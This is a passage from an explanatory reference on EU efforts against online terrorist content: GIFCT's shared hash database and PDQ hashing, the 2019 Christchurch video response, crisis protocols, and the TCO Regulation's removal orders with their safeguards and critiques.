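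The campaign against Iran's Revolutionary Guard, a branch of the country's armed forces, had the aims closest to those of the Telegram action. The EU put the Guard on its terrorist list on 19 February 2026, six days after the campaign began. Investigators collected links and also mapped the Guard's websites and the companies hosting them, according to Albanian Daily News' *EU Targets Iran's Revolutionary Guard Propaganda Ecosystem in an Online Crackdown*. Some of the material was AI-generated video glorifying the Guard. X then withheld the Guard's main account, which had more than 150,000 followers, from users in the EU. This cut off followers in the EU from any new videos on the account, AI-generated or not, but did not affect followers elsewhere. The Guard also used hosting companies in countries from Russia to the United States, so no single company could have closed down the whole network.

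The Com is a loose set of online groups that pressure young people into self-harm, sexual exploitation and violence. It would be harder to break up because it has no central structure or common ideology. According to Europol, its members gain status by producing or extorting ever more extreme material, and they use coded language and emojis that adults may not understand. The campaign's stated aims included disrupting this network and finding new investigative leads, but Europol's announcement gave only the number of links referred, not the removal rate or the number of accounts closed.

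Europol also noted that social media algorithms show The Com's content to young people who have not searched for it. This weakens the case for relying on account removals. In 2019, the operator of a deleted Telegram channel had to win back its subscribers, but on a platform that recommends posts from accounts with no followers, the operator may only need to open a new account and upload another video. The platform would also have to stop recommending such material.

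## The shared hash database and the Christchurch video

If a platform keeps a fingerprint, or hash, of a video file, its software can block later uploads of that file before anyone sees them, even from new accounts. Internet companies have shared these hashes for ten years. Their hardest test came in March 2019, when people tried to upload copies of the Christchurch video to Facebook more than a million times in a day.

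### Four companies and a common list

On 5 December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced that they would share hashes of the most extreme terrorist images and videos they had removed. Until then, a video that Facebook had deleted could still be uploaded to YouTube, whose staff had to find and assess it themselves. Each company would use its own definition of terrorist content, choose which hashes to contribute, and apply its own rules when another company's hash matched something on its service. In 2017 the four companies founded GIFCT, which now runs the database.

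GIFCT had 39 members by the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). Seven had joined that year, including TikTok, Snap, Roblox and the AI company Anthropic, while X (formerly Twitter) had left. To join, a company must ban terrorist activity in its public rules, let users report content and appeal removals, publish regular transparency reports and publicly commit to human rights. Terrorists have good reason to prefer sites that barely moderate their content, and such sites would not meet these requirements.

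Joining GIFCT does not automatically connect a company to the database. GIFCT names 23 companies and services that use it or are preparing to, including Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Discord, Dropbox and MEGA. TikTok, Snap and Roblox are not among them, and neither is Telegram. Only GIFCT and members that have completed an information-sharing agreement have access, so Europol's analysts cannot search the database or add to it. A Europol referral can still lead to an entry, but only if the company that removes the item chooses to hash it.

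### What may enter, and what a match does

When a member company finds a terrorist video on its service, it computes a hash of the video and adds the hash to the database if the video fits GIFCT's inclusion criteria. Labels describe the type of content and any group behind it. The company shares no information about the uploader, and nobody can turn the hash back into the video.

Later, somebody uploads the same video to a second member's service. That company's software computes a hash, searches the database and finds the match. According to GIFCT, the software then flags the upload for human review, and the company acts under its own policies. It may delete the video, or leave it up because the uploader is a news organisation. Adding a hash to the database does not remove anything from another member's service.

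At first, companies could add only images and videos from groups on the United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State to the database. In 2019 GIFCT began accepting recordings that attackers make of their own violence, and after a review in 2021 it added attackers' manifestos and propaganda documents that carry a group's branding. GIFCT describes these expansions partly as a response to the bias towards Islamist extremism in counterterrorism generally. Companies can now add an item because of the group that made it, the behaviour it shows or the attack it comes from.

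GIFCT's public summary of the criteria does not mention AI-generated material. A video that Islamic State's media staff generated with AI and released under the group's name would presumably qualify like any other release. An anonymous admirer's AI re-enactment of an attack is a harder case, because the labels for specific attacks cover what the perpetrators produced. A company would have to enter the re-enactment in the database as glorification and judge it severe enough to include.

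At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes for about 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. That is nearly six hashes per item. Some of the extra hashes are for altered copies, and some may be different types of hash for the same file.

GIFCT (2025) also put the number of distinct items at the end of 2024 at about 408,000. Members added some 123,500 hashes during 2025, yet the number of distinct items hardly changed. Both year-end totals are rounded, and members also delete entries, so new items may have replaced old ones. Still, the figures suggest that many of the added hashes were for further copies of known material.

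### Exact copies and near copies

The database accepts two kinds of hash. One is a cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-256, which identifies exact copies. It is a fixed-length number calculated from the whole file. Identical files always produce the same number, but a file that differs by a single bit produces a completely different one. Platforms routinely compress uploaded pictures, so two copies that look the same often have different cryptographic hashes.

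A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like. One widely used version is PDQ, which Facebook launched in 2019 and which reduces any image to 256 bits, each either 0 or 1. The software works in four steps:

1. It converts the image to shades of grey and shrinks it to 64 by 64 pixels, which discards fine detail.
2. It describes the small image as a mixture of wave patterns, some broad (such as a gradual change from a dark left side to a bright right side) and some fine.
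3. It keeps the strengths of 256 broad patterns and finds their median.
4. It writes a 1 for every pattern stronger than the median and a 0 for every other.

Minor edits mostly change fine detail or shift the whole image in the same direction, so most of the 256 comparisons with the median give the same result.

To compare two images, the software counts the positions at which their hashes differ, called the Hamming distance. For example, the eight-bit hashes 10110010 and 10100011 have a distance of 2 because they differ in the fourth and eighth positions. For PDQ, the distance ranges from 0 to 256, and a usual rule is to treat two images as a match if it is 31 or less.

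In the example of the library's fox poster from the beginning of this reference, the brightened copy might differ from the original in 14 bits (the numbers here are invented), which is well inside the limit. The owl poster might differ in 126 bits, so the software would report no match.

The second figure is roughly what chance would produce. If the bits of two unrelated images are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, then comparing the hashes is like tossing a coin 256 times and counting the heads:

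- expected distance: 256 × ½ = 128
- standard deviation: √(256 × ½ × ½) = √64 = 8

A distance of 31 is therefore about 12 standard deviations below the average, since (128 − 31) / 8 ≈ 12. Two unrelated images come that close with a probability of around 1 in 10<sup>37</sup>. A platform that compared a billion uploads a day with 2.4 million hashes would be very unlikely to get a single accidental match, even over the age of the universe.

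However, if the platform doubled the threshold to 64 to catch more heavily edited copies, the same calculation would give about four accidental matches a week.

Real images are less random than coin tosses. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, compared about 50 million pairs of unrelated photographs from a collection of a million on the photo-sharing site Flickr. On average, the PDQ hashes in a pair differed in half their bits, as the theory predicts, and the distances clustered tightly around that average. But propaganda images often share a layout, a flag or a block of text on a plain background, so two of them may resemble each other more than two unrelated Flickr photographs do. The figure of 1 in 10<sup>37</sup> therefore describes an ideal case and is not an error rate for terrorist content.

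Whether the threshold catches enough edited copies has to be tested. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, cite earlier research in which many ordinary edits changed less than a tenth of an image's hash, while most pairs of different images differed in more than three-tenths of the hash. For PDQ, that means fewer than 26 bits for the edits and more than 76 for the different images, so the threshold of 31 falls between them.

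Madden and colleagues also tested PDQ and two similar systems against deliberate attempts to disguise an image. They found the systems notably robust when the attacker was limited to a realistic number of attempts and had to keep the image looking much the same. Some earlier studies without those limits had reached more pessimistic conclusions. The result was clearest for PDQ and more mixed for the other two. The test used 100 images, so it supports only cautious confidence in the method.

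Footage has the same hash in a news report as on a supporters' channel, so no threshold can solve the problem of context. This is one reason terrorist hash lists are small compared with those for child abuse material, according to *Understanding hash list sizes* by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps platforms find terrorist content.

### One film and 1.5 million copies

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Fewer than 200 people watched the 17-minute broadcast, according to Facebook's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (2019), and none of them reported it. The first user report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began, 12 minutes after it ended. The video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it.

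Hash matching could not detect the film during that half hour because nobody had yet identified it. Before Facebook learned of the film, a user of the forum 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. The film had spread beyond Facebook after only a few thousand views.

Once Facebook had the original, it computed a hash and set its systems to remove similar videos automatically. In the first 24 hours it removed about 1.5 million copies, blocking more than 1.2 million of them at upload, according to Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019). It took down the other 300,000 or so after users had posted them.

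Facebook thus stopped about 80% of the copies it found before anyone could watch them there. This figure excludes the copies it did not find. If there were another 300,000 of those, the share would fall to two-thirds. The figure also counts uploads rather than people, and one determined user may have made many of them.

The video spread in many versions. Facebook found that some, such as recordings of a screen playing the video, were harder to detect from the images, so it added a system that compared the audio. It also shared more than 800 visually distinct versions with other companies through GIFCT's database. If those 800 versions accounted for all 1.5 million copies, each would have accounted for almost 1,900 uploads on average, so a single database entry could save a lot of work. This ratio is only a rough guide because Facebook may have kept finding versions after the first day.

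Matching worked as far as it did because every version came from one film. Edited and re-recorded copies still contained stretches of the same 17 minutes, with the same scenes in the same order and mostly the same sound. Reviewers had to decide only once that the film was terrorist propaganda, and could then apply that decision to each new version. If an admirer of the gunman had made a new film with the same message, neither the pictures nor the sound would have matched.

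The database's own rules were less well prepared. In March 2019 they still covered only groups on the UN sanctions list, and the gunman was a white supremacist who belonged to none of them. GIFCT had to create a separate label for the attack that day. It has since created labels for twelve other attacks that perpetrators or their accomplices filmed. The five with the most entries illustrate how unevenly such films spread:

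| Attack | Date | Hashes at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Udaipur, India | June 2022 | 119,764 |
| Christchurch, New Zealand | March 2019 | 90,772 |
| Buffalo, United States | May 2022 | 46,280 |
| Halle, Germany | October 2019 | 32,258 |
| Odintsovo, Russia | December 2025 | 6,652 |

The first four account for 95% of all hashes with an attack label, while a 2023 attack in Louisville has three. The Odintsovo attack took place on 16 December 2025, so members registered all 6,652 of its hashes in about two weeks. The 90,772 hashes for Christchurch are not directly comparable with the 800 versions of 2019, because copies with differences too small for a viewer to notice can have separate hashes. But they do show that people were still altering and reposting the film long after the attack. GIFCT links the growing counts to continuing attempts to share new versions and escape detection.

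Old files can stay online indefinitely on services that don't check the database. An August 2026 study by GIFCT and the UK Home Office found that extremist material remained available on file-sharing services despite hash matching, bans and reporting systems. Links to those files on other sites were especially hard to monitor, and the 8chan user advertised a copy of the Christchurch video through such a link in 2019.

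### The crisis protocols

Facebook's half-hour delay and the video's spread across services led governments and companies to plan for the next attack. In May 2019 New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, in which governments and companies promised, among other things, to coordinate their responses to such events. In October 2019 the members of the EU Internet Forum adopted the EU Crisis Protocol, a voluntary arrangement under which national authorities, Europol and companies exchange information when terrorist content spreads rapidly across borders.

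GIFCT set up its own procedure, the Content Incident Protocol, and first activated it on 9 October 2019, when a gunman broadcast an attack on a synagogue in Halle. The activation alerted member companies and let them add hashes of the attacker's video to the shared database under a common label. Companies no longer had to decide during an attack whether such a video was eligible for the database.

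In September 2025 GIFCT replaced the protocol with three kinds of response:

- A Perpetrator Content Incident applies when an attacker or accomplice has produced footage. Only this response opens the database to hashes from the attack.
- A Digital Footprint Incident applies when the attacker left no footage but had a significant presence online, such as accounts that members may want to examine.
- An Incident Advisory applies when the facts are still unclear or the event has no obvious end.

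GIFCT needs its Operating Board's formal approval to declare a Perpetrator Content Incident. Staff then review the footage, notify member companies and inform the governments concerned. Afterwards GIFCT holds a debriefing with officials and civil-society groups.

In 2025, GIFCT and its members alerted one another to 113 violent incidents, and GIFCT formally activated its framework for 14 of them. Only two of the 14, the attacks in Odintsovo and in Pirkkala, Finland, involved hash sharing. In the other 12, companies exchanged background information and threat assessments. Hashing is thus used in a minority of attacks, though that minority may be growing. GIFCT's *News* page lists four Perpetrator Content Incidents in September and October 2026 alone, after attacks in Rome, Umhlali in South Africa, Bistrița in Romania and Kuching in Malaysia.

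AI makes the first hours after an attack more confusing because people can generate fake footage of it. According to GIFCT, participants in the review that preceded the 2025 changes were widely concerned about such material. Fake footage gives staff extra work because they must establish which video is the attacker's before they label it. If they add a fake to the database by mistake, its hash will match copies of the fake but not the real video.

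In February 2026 the European Commission announced that it would upgrade the EU Crisis Protocol into an EU Online Crisis Response Framework, under which the police and online services would begin to cooperate "at an early stage before a crisis fully emerges". The announcement gave no procedure, trigger or date. If the new framework used the broad definition of an "online crisis situation" from the proposed Europol law, companies could come under pressure to act against a bystander's lawful footage.

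Earlier cooperation could shorten the delay that hurt Facebook in 2019. If a contact had already been on duty, New Zealand's police might have alerted the company before the first user did. But cooperation could not have produced a hash before someone obtained the video.

### Who can check the database

Civil-liberties groups object that outsiders cannot inspect the database, so journalists, researchers and people whose posts are removed cannot find out whether a lawful video is in it. Errors may also have wider effects than a mistaken Europol referral, which leads one company to review one web address. If a company enters a hash by mistake, it may affect the same video on every service that checks the database.

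GIFCT's main safeguard is that each member makes its own decision about a match. This works when a person looks at the upload, as in GIFCT's description of the process. It offers much less protection when software removes matches automatically, as Facebook's did after Christchurch. Nobody could have reviewed 1.2 million uploads in a day, and there was little reason to review copies of such an unambiguous film. Applying the same automation to the rest of the database would be dangerous.

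Much of the rest is less clear-cut. About 92% of all hashes are labelled by the behaviour shown, and 76% of these labels are for glorification of terrorist acts. Recruitment and instruction together make up only 6%. Officials interviewed by FRA about removal orders also had the most trouble with the concept of glorification. GIFCT says it restricts the list to severe content on which its members broadly agree, and they may well apply the glorification label more narrowly than a prosecutor would, but outsiders cannot test this.

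Members can comment on one another's entries, and nearly all the comments agree with the labels. However, only about 2% of hashes had any comment at the end of 2025, the same share as a year earlier. Members may comment mainly on entries they have already looked at for other reasons, so their agreement is weak evidence that the other 98% are labeled correctly.

Publishing the database's 2.4 million hashes would not let critics check whether the entries are correct, because nobody can turn a hash back into a picture. It would also help people check whether their own files would escape detection. A useful inspection requires the original images and videos, which GIFCT does not store. The member companies hold them and delete them when their retention periods end. Some members then withdraw the hash, but GIFCT's rules, as it describes them, leave this to the member, so a hash can stay in the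 database after the only evidence that it was correct has been deleted.

GIFCT says its advisory committee has included civil-society experts and officials from several governments, the EU and the United Nations, and it announced a new Independent Advisory Council on 18 November 2026. But the access rules give advisers no right to search the database, and the companies retain control. GIFCT's *Governance* page describes an Operating Board made up of Meta, Microsoft, YouTube and up to two members that the other companies elect. Discord and Twitch hold those two seats in 2026.

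A working group led by START, an American research consortium on terrorism, has recommended ways to make the database more transparent and accurate, and GIFCT has said it will act on recommendations. Independent reviewers could check the database most directly by examining a random sample of new entries while the companies still have the originals, and publishing the share that did not meet the criteria. This would take staff time and require careful handling of personal data, but it would not reveal any hashes.

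Giving public authorities a larger role could improve accountability, since the bodies that already supervise Europol would oversee its planned database of content fingerprints, while they do not oversee GIFCT. But it could also put more pressure on companies. A company is free to ignore a hash from another company, but may find it harder to disregard a match when the police supplied the hash. Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* describes a similar effect with Ireland's central bank. Because the bank is a trusted flagger, its signals about illegal content in its field place greater legal obligations on platforms.

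## The one-hour removal order and what it added to voluntary referral

Companies can legally ignore a referral, but they risk a heavy fine if they persistently ignore removal orders. Authorities still send about 56 referrals for every order. The law may have done more to change how companies respond to referrals than to replace referrals with orders.

### From goodwill to obligation

Member states had some power to compel removal before 2022. The 2017 Directive on combating terrorism obliged them to provide for the prompt removal of public provocation hosted on their territory. FRA explains that they mostly did this during criminal proceedings, with a judge or prosecutor involved. Such proceedings are slow compared with the spread of a video, and each country's powers largely ended at its border.

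Referrals were faster but depended on companies' goodwill. In March 2018 the Commission recommended that companies act on referrals of terrorist content within an hour, with no penalty if they did not. In September it proposed a law to make the one-hour limit binding. The Christchurch attack took place while the Parliament and the Council were negotiating, and they adopted the TCO Regulation in April 2021.

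The Commission had wanted the law to cover referrals too. Critics asked who would be accountable when a company deleted something that the police had only suggested it review. The final text leaves referrals unregulated, mentioning only in its preamble that authorities may continue to use them. Officials can therefore use either a removal order or a referral for the same material, with no common rule for choosing between them.

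### One order, step by step

Suppose the Islamic State supporter from the earlier example also posts his video on a site whose EU headquarters are in Ireland, and the Dutch authority, the ATKM, finds it. The ATKM is an independent regulator that deals with online terrorist and child sexual abuse material and has no role in prosecutions.

The ATKM's order must give the video's exact web address, explain why the video is terrorist content and tell the company how to challenge the decision. The procedure then runs as follows:

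| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the order | The ATKM asks the police whether removal would harm an investigation. If it has never sent this company an order, it explains the procedure at least 12 hours in advance, except in an emergency. |
| Receipt | The company receives the order and the Irish authority receives a copy. |
| Within 1 hour | The company removes the video or blocks it throughout the EU. |
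| Within 48 hours of learning of the order | The company or the uploader may ask the Irish authority to scrutinise it. |
| Within 72 hours of that request | The Irish authority decides whether the order seriously or manifestly breaches the Regulation or fundamental rights. It can also examine the order unasked, within 72 hours of receiving its copy. |
| For six months | The company keeps the video in case it has to restore it or investigators need it. |

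If the Irish authority finds a serious breach, the order loses its effect and the company must restore the video, unless the video breaks the company's own rules. But the company has to remove the video first. It can delay only if the order contains an obvious error, lacks necessary information or is technically impossible to carry out. It cannot delay because it disagrees with the ATKM about whether the video is terrorist content.

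An uploader who uses the full 48 hours may wait five days for a decision. The delay matters little for a propaganda video, but a wrongly removed report about a recent attack would have lost most of its readers by then. FRA also found that authorities are unsure when to scrutinise another country's order and by what criteria, and that they may simply trust the colleagues who issued it.

Besides carrying orders to companies, PERCI helps authorities scrutinise foreign orders and check whether a removal would interfere with another country's investigation. Officials told FRA that it makes their work much easier. However, the law does not require anyone to use it. Some large companies insist on their own forms, which are incompatible with PERCI and leave out some necessary information.

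A company that systematically or persistently misses the one-hour deadline can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. The ATKM has not fined anyone, according to *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026), a study for WODC, the Dutch justice ministry's research centre.

### The case for and against the hour

The argument for the deadline is that terrorist content spreads fast. Officials, company staff and outside experts interviewed by FRA all accepted that an attacker's manifesto or footage of an attack needs to be removed very quickly. Some doubted that this applies to everything the law covers, such as an old propaganda video with few viewers.

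The authorities' behaviour supports those doubts. Some officials said they would accept removal within 24 hours, and experts outside government said some authorities collect several items and send the orders together. A company may then have one hour to deal with a batch that the authority has been assembling for some time.

The hour also starts only when the company receives the order. WODC found that the main delays come earlier, during legal assessment, paperwork and the check with the police. For a company that has never received an order, the advance notice alone normally puts the deadline at least 13 hours after the authority's first message. High compliance with the one-hour rule is therefore weak evidence of how long the public could see the material.

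The deadline is hardest for small companies to meet. A large platform can have staff on duty around the clock, but everyone at a two-person start-up in another time zone may be asleep when an order arrives. One company expert told FRA that start-ups are very unlikely to meet any deadline under 24 hours. Officials also described small firms that had prepared carefully and large platforms with tiny or unprepared teams, so size is not the whole explanation. The EU funded three projects between 2022 and 2025 to help smaller providers comply, but many providers showed little interest. Some may have feared that attending the training would look like admitting to a terrorism problem.

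The more serious objection is about who decides what is illegal. In 2020 France's Constitutional Council struck down a national one-hour rule for terrorist content, partly because the authorities alone judged what was illegal and a company had no time to get a court ruling before it had to comply. The TCO Regulation has more safeguards than the French rule did, including scrutiny by a second country, but they also apply only after the content is removed. FRA points out that the European Court of Human Rights has doubted whether court review protects speech sufficiently when it comes only afterwards and only on request.

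Companies differ in how closely they review removal orders. Some large ones try to assess the content within the hour but often have to remove it before the authority has answered their questions. Others remove it immediately and review it later, or simply trust the authority. A small provider with no lawyer and a possible fine has a strong incentive to trust the authority.

### Measures that could affect the next upload

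Besides the removal order, the TCO Regulation has a much less well-known tool that could affect later uploads. A company must take "specific measures" to protect its service if an authority decides that the company is "exposed to terrorist content", usually because it has received at least two final removal orders within 12 months. The company might hire more moderators, make it easier for users to report content or install software that detects terrorist material. It chooses the measures and reports on them, and the authority can demand more if they don't work.

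The authority cannot require the company to monitor everything its users post or to use automated tools. EU law has banned general monitoring obligations since 2000 to keep governments from making private companies inspect all online speech.

This ban makes new material difficult to handle, because nobody can identify a video that has never appeared before without examining uploads that are mostly lawful. The ban limits what an authority may demand, but a company may still choose to scan every upload, and that could well be the cheapest way to satisfy the regulator. FRA warns that companies may adopt intrusive tools and block lawful content for this reason, or may do so even before any decision is made, to avoid being designated as exposed.

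Authorities have made little use of this power. By the end of 2023, the European Commission knew of no authority that had found a provider to be exposed. Only the country where a provider has its main EU establishment can make that finding, so Ireland is responsible for many of the largest platforms. Its media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, made decisions about TikTok, X and Instagram in November 2024.

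The ATKM had taken no such decision by June 2026. WODC calls this a missed opportunity and attributes it to the lack of a clear common framework for using the power and judging whether a company's measures are good enough. For generated propaganda, this is probably the largest gap in how authorities apply the law, because they are well practised in ordering the removal of single items but have little experience of getting a company to deal with items that nobody has reported yet.

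### The Commission's evaluation

InfoEUROPA's *Evaluación Reglamento sobre contenidos terroristas en línea* (2026) lists the Commission's evaluation of the law as COM(2026) 643 final, dated 26 November 2026. The consultancy Ecorys and its partners prepared a supporting study. One partner, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, describes the study's scope in *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2021/784 addressing the dissemination of terrorist content online*. The study covered all 27 member states. The researchers assessed the law's relevance, effectiveness, efficiency, coherence with other laws and added value over national action, and examined its safeguards and effects on fundamental rights.

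The study covers June 2022 to the end of 2024, so it stops almost two years before the Commission adopted the evaluation and before much of the recent improvement in AI-generated video.

Member states issued more than 3,400 removal orders and sent almost 190,000 referrals between July 2023 and October 2026, according to The Brussels Times. Orders made up less than 2% of the combined total, averaging about 85 a month, compared with about 4,750 referrals.

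Removal orders and referrals both started slowly. By the end of 2023, 23 member states had appointed authorities to issue orders, according to eucrim's *Report on the Dissemination of Terrorist Content Online*. Agence Europe's *Removal of terrorist content online* records 349 orders issued by then. The European Commission (2024) counted at least 14,615 referrals in PERCI's first six months, or roughly 2,400 a month. Since January 2024 the monthly average has been more than twice that.

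Authorities appear to have issued orders more often in 2026 than in the previous two years. WODC reports that the ATKM issued about 330 orders in 2024 and 2025, around 20% of all orders in the EU. This implies an EU total of some 1,650 in those two years, or 69 a month. If the two sources count orders in the same way, that leaves at least 1,400 for the first ten months of 2026, or about 140 a month. The estimate is rough because the 20% is rounded, but moderate rounding would not remove the increase. Without yearly figures for referrals, it is impossible to say whether authorities have also begun to prefer orders to referrals.

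As of April 2025, companies had removed the content in 92% of cases after an order, compared with the 91.4% that Europol reported for voluntary referrals in its unit's first year. Orders are often used in harder cases, because many authorities save them for companies that ignore referrals. A 92% removal rate among those companies would be impressive, but the published figure combines them with all the others.

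The 92% also does not show how many companies met the deadline. Officials told FRA that some removals came 15 minutes late and a few took a couple of days. Results were better in the Netherlands, where companies carried out almost all orders on time. Companies with no office or legal representative in the EU probably account for some of the failures elsewhere. The law requires them to appoint a representative, but some have not, and authorities struggle to reach them.

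The Commission concluded that the rules have been effective in curbing terrorism and extremism online, according to Al Bayan's *المفوضية الأوروبية* (2026). The removal figures support only the narrower claim that an order usually gets an item taken down, which is also what WODC concluded about the Netherlands. WODC could not establish whether the law had reduced terrorist content overall, because nobody had measured how much there was before, and because material often moves to other platforms or to private channels that the law does not cover. It still considered it plausible that the law makes some terrorist content less visible.

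### Why authorities still prefer to ask

An order takes more work than a referral. An official has to write a formal statement of reasons, which is easy for a branded Islamic State video but much harder for a meme. In some countries a second body must approve the order or give an opinion. With a referral, the official can skip these steps, and companies usually respond within 24 hours. According to FRA, most countries therefore begin with a referral and use an order when the content is urgent or the company is known to ignore requests.

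Referrals also cover more material than removal orders, because a company can remove a post that breaks its own rules without deciding whether it is terrorist content. This helps officials but can be dangerous for users. Half of the company experts whom FRA interviewed preferred referrals, and some saw no need for orders. FRA interviewed only a small group of these experts because several relevant companies refused to take part.

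Part of the gap may come from how PERCI counts referrals. Police forces refer links in bulk during Referral Action Days, and the audio campaign of March 2026 covered 17,298 links. If those links went through PERCI and each counted as a referral, that campaign would account for 9% of all referrals in 40 months. The ratio of 56 to 1 may therefore exaggerate how often officials choose a referral over an order when handling a single item.

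The Netherlands is unusual in relying on orders alone, so its experience gives some idea of how a system without referrals would work. The ATKM issued 330 orders in two years, or about 14 a month. Its specialists search for content by hand, and usually more than one assesses each item. About three-quarters of the items they flag never lead to an order. Some are worrying but do not clearly meet the legal definition, and others disappear before the order is ready. If each order covered one item, the ATKM flagged roughly 1,300 items in two years, fewer than two a day.

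Some of this slowness comes from the Dutch set-up rather than from removal orders themselves. The ATKM has no automated detection tools and no direct access to Europol's hash lists or to Check-the-Web, Europol's library of assessed propaganda, so it may have to assess a video that Europol's analysts have already assessed. WODC recommends giving it access and investing in detection software. Better software would find more candidates, but people would still have to assess them and write the reasons, so the queue might move from detection to assessment.

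Supporters of referrals argue that this is why authorities should ask first and order removal only when asking fails. Companies act within a day in most cases, officials save their limited time for urgent or difficult ones, and they can still issue an order if a company refuses. The European Commission reported in its first review that companies had become more responsive to referrals since the law took effect, which suggests that the power to issue orders can be useful even when authorities don't use it.

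The same development worries critics, who argue that a request is no longer really voluntary if companies comply because an order may follow. The rule on exposed providers adds to the pressure, because two orders within a year can lead to a designation, while referrals cannot. A company can largely avoid this risk by always complying with referrals.

A user whose post is removed after a referral also has none of the TCO Regulation's safeguards. No second country scrutinises the request, and the user has no right under the Regulation to have the post restored. A removal order comes from a named authority, which declares the content illegal and is responsible if it is wrong. After a referral, the authority can reply that the company made the decision, even though the company may have deleted the post mainly because the police pointed it out.

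Both readings fit the published evidence. Deciding between them would require data on how often companies refused referrals before and after 2022, and how often a refusal led to an order. If companies still refused a fair number of weak referrals without consequences, the critics' objection would be much weaker. But member states do not have to report on referrals.

### Errors that nobody contests

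The European Commission knew of no removal order that had been challenged by the end of 2023. FRA also found no court challenges, and the Dutch authority had received no objection or appeal by June 2026.

One possible explanation is that the orders are correct. Officials told FRA that they pursue only clear cases, and a supporter of Islamic State is unlikely to go to court over a deleted video. WODC found no sign that the ATKM systematically removes lawful content. It relied on documents, 28 interviews, workshops and case studies of other countries. These methods would probably reveal a pattern of complaints but could easily miss a mistaken order that nobody complained about.

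A user whose post was removed by mistake may also have good reasons not to appeal. The user may have to start proceedings in another country, possibly in a foreign language, about a post that has lost its relevance. The company must tell the user that the content has been removed, but it has to explain the reasons and the right to challenge the order only if the user asks. On security grounds, an authority can also forbid the company to disclose anything for a limited time. The company could appeal, but it has little to gain from a dispute with the authorities over one user's post.

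The law also requires companies to run a complaints system and answer within two weeks, but only for content they remove under specific measures. A user whose content was removed because of an order has to go to court or ask for cross-border scrutiny. Internal complaints may not help much, since FRA found that some companies use automated tools to handle them without effective human supervision.

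The exemption for journalism, education, art and research has had little testing either. Officials gave FRA the example of a video that would clearly have been terrorist content if a university had not posted it for teaching. They identify such cases partly by knowing who posted the content. One official said, "Educational platforms, we don't touch them, if we know them." That approach protects a well-known university but may not protect an exiled journalist with a new channel, especially since terrorist groups sometimes present propaganda as news. In several countries the authority may consult a media regulator before it issues an order, but no country requires this.

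Published statistics can't settle the matter. The law requires companies and authorities to publish annual reports on their work, but *EU Terrorist Content Online Regulation*, a dataset that collects these reports for 2022 to 2025, comes with a warning that the figures are not comparable between publishers. Companies define terrorist content differently, and many do not separate content they found themselves from content the authorities referred. A reinstatement rate calculated from such a report could mostly reflect mistakes by the company's own software, in which case it would not measure the accuracy of removal orders.

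The Commission was slow to organise its own data collection. In February 2024, 20 months after the law began to apply, it published its first report on the law and its *Monitoring programme for Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2024). This was more than eight months late, according to EDRi (2024), a network of digital rights groups.

### Whose content the orders cover

About 84% of the removal orders that authorities had sent through PERCI by March 2025 concerned jihadist content, and about 13% concerned right-wing extremist content, according to Europol data quoted by FRA. Jihadists carried out 24 of the 58 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2024 (41%). Their attacks were also the deadliest, so some extra attention to jihadist content is reasonable. The number of attacks is also a poor measure of how much propaganda exists.

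Officials' heavy reliance on international lists of terrorist organisations also contributes to the imbalance, because these lists contain many jihadist groups but few right-wing ones. Officials can treat a video from a listed group as terrorist content almost automatically. Right-wing material often consists of jokes, memes and coded language with no group's name on it, so it takes longer to assess. Some officials told FRA that the law applies only to jihadist content, but its definition of terrorist content does not distinguish between ideologies.

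Relying on lists makes officials less likely to remove lawful speech, but it could also mean they don't act on much AI-generated propaganda. An AI-generated video may not carry any group's logo, and its maker may not belong to a group. Officials would then have to do the same slow assessment that already deters them from acting against right-wing memes.

FRA's main concern for Muslims and Arabic speakers is that authorities will remove too much. Authorities examine more Arabic content than most other kinds, and they can easily misread it because a phrase may mean different things in different dialects and machine translation is of limited help. Religious language is also hard to interpret, and some officials said they consulted experts on Islam or checked references to the Qur'an before they could decide whether a post was terrorist content.

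The Commission's first report recorded an increase in removal orders after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, particularly in Germany, as Agence Europe noted. Several people told FRA in interviews that these orders mostly targeted pro-Palestinian content. That could include both Hamas propaganda, which the law clearly covers, and expressions of sympathy for civilians, which it does not. The interviews don't show how many orders targeted content outside the law's scope.

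FRA's evidence therefore shows a risk of discrimination but not its extent. It comes from interviews in the second half of 2024, when few officials and companies had much experience with the law. A high share of jihadist content would not be discriminatory if the orders were accurate. Testing for discrimination would require checking whether authorities make more mistakes with Arabic posts than with German or French ones, but nobody has published error rates by language. FRA recommends that countries regularly review their orders and referrals for signs of discrimination, which could produce these error rates.

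The harm may also extend to people whose posts stay online. Experts told FRA that members of affected communities may stop posting about certain subjects because they fear attracting the attention of counter-terrorism authorities. WODC found no sign of such an effect in the Netherlands, though people who avoid posting about a subject are hard to identify.

### Plans to revise the law

The European Commission (2026) promised in its February 2026 counter-terrorism agenda to "consider revising" the TCO Regulation on the basis of the evaluation. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced revision of Terrorist Content Online Regulation* (2026) overstates this commitment. eucrim's *Commission Presents New ProtectEU Counterterrorism Agenda* more accurately calls the revision possible. The Brussels Times and Al Bayan reported on the finished evaluation without mentioning a proposal for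 a new text.

FRA suggests that the Commission reconsider the term "glorification" and let companies with well-founded doubts about an order contest it before removing the content. Companies could abuse this exception to gain time, so it would have to be narrow, perhaps excluding footage of an ongoing attack. FRA also wants companies to tell users about their right to challenge an order without waiting to be asked, and countries to publish figures on referrals. These two changes would take little effort and would make wrongful removals easier to detect.

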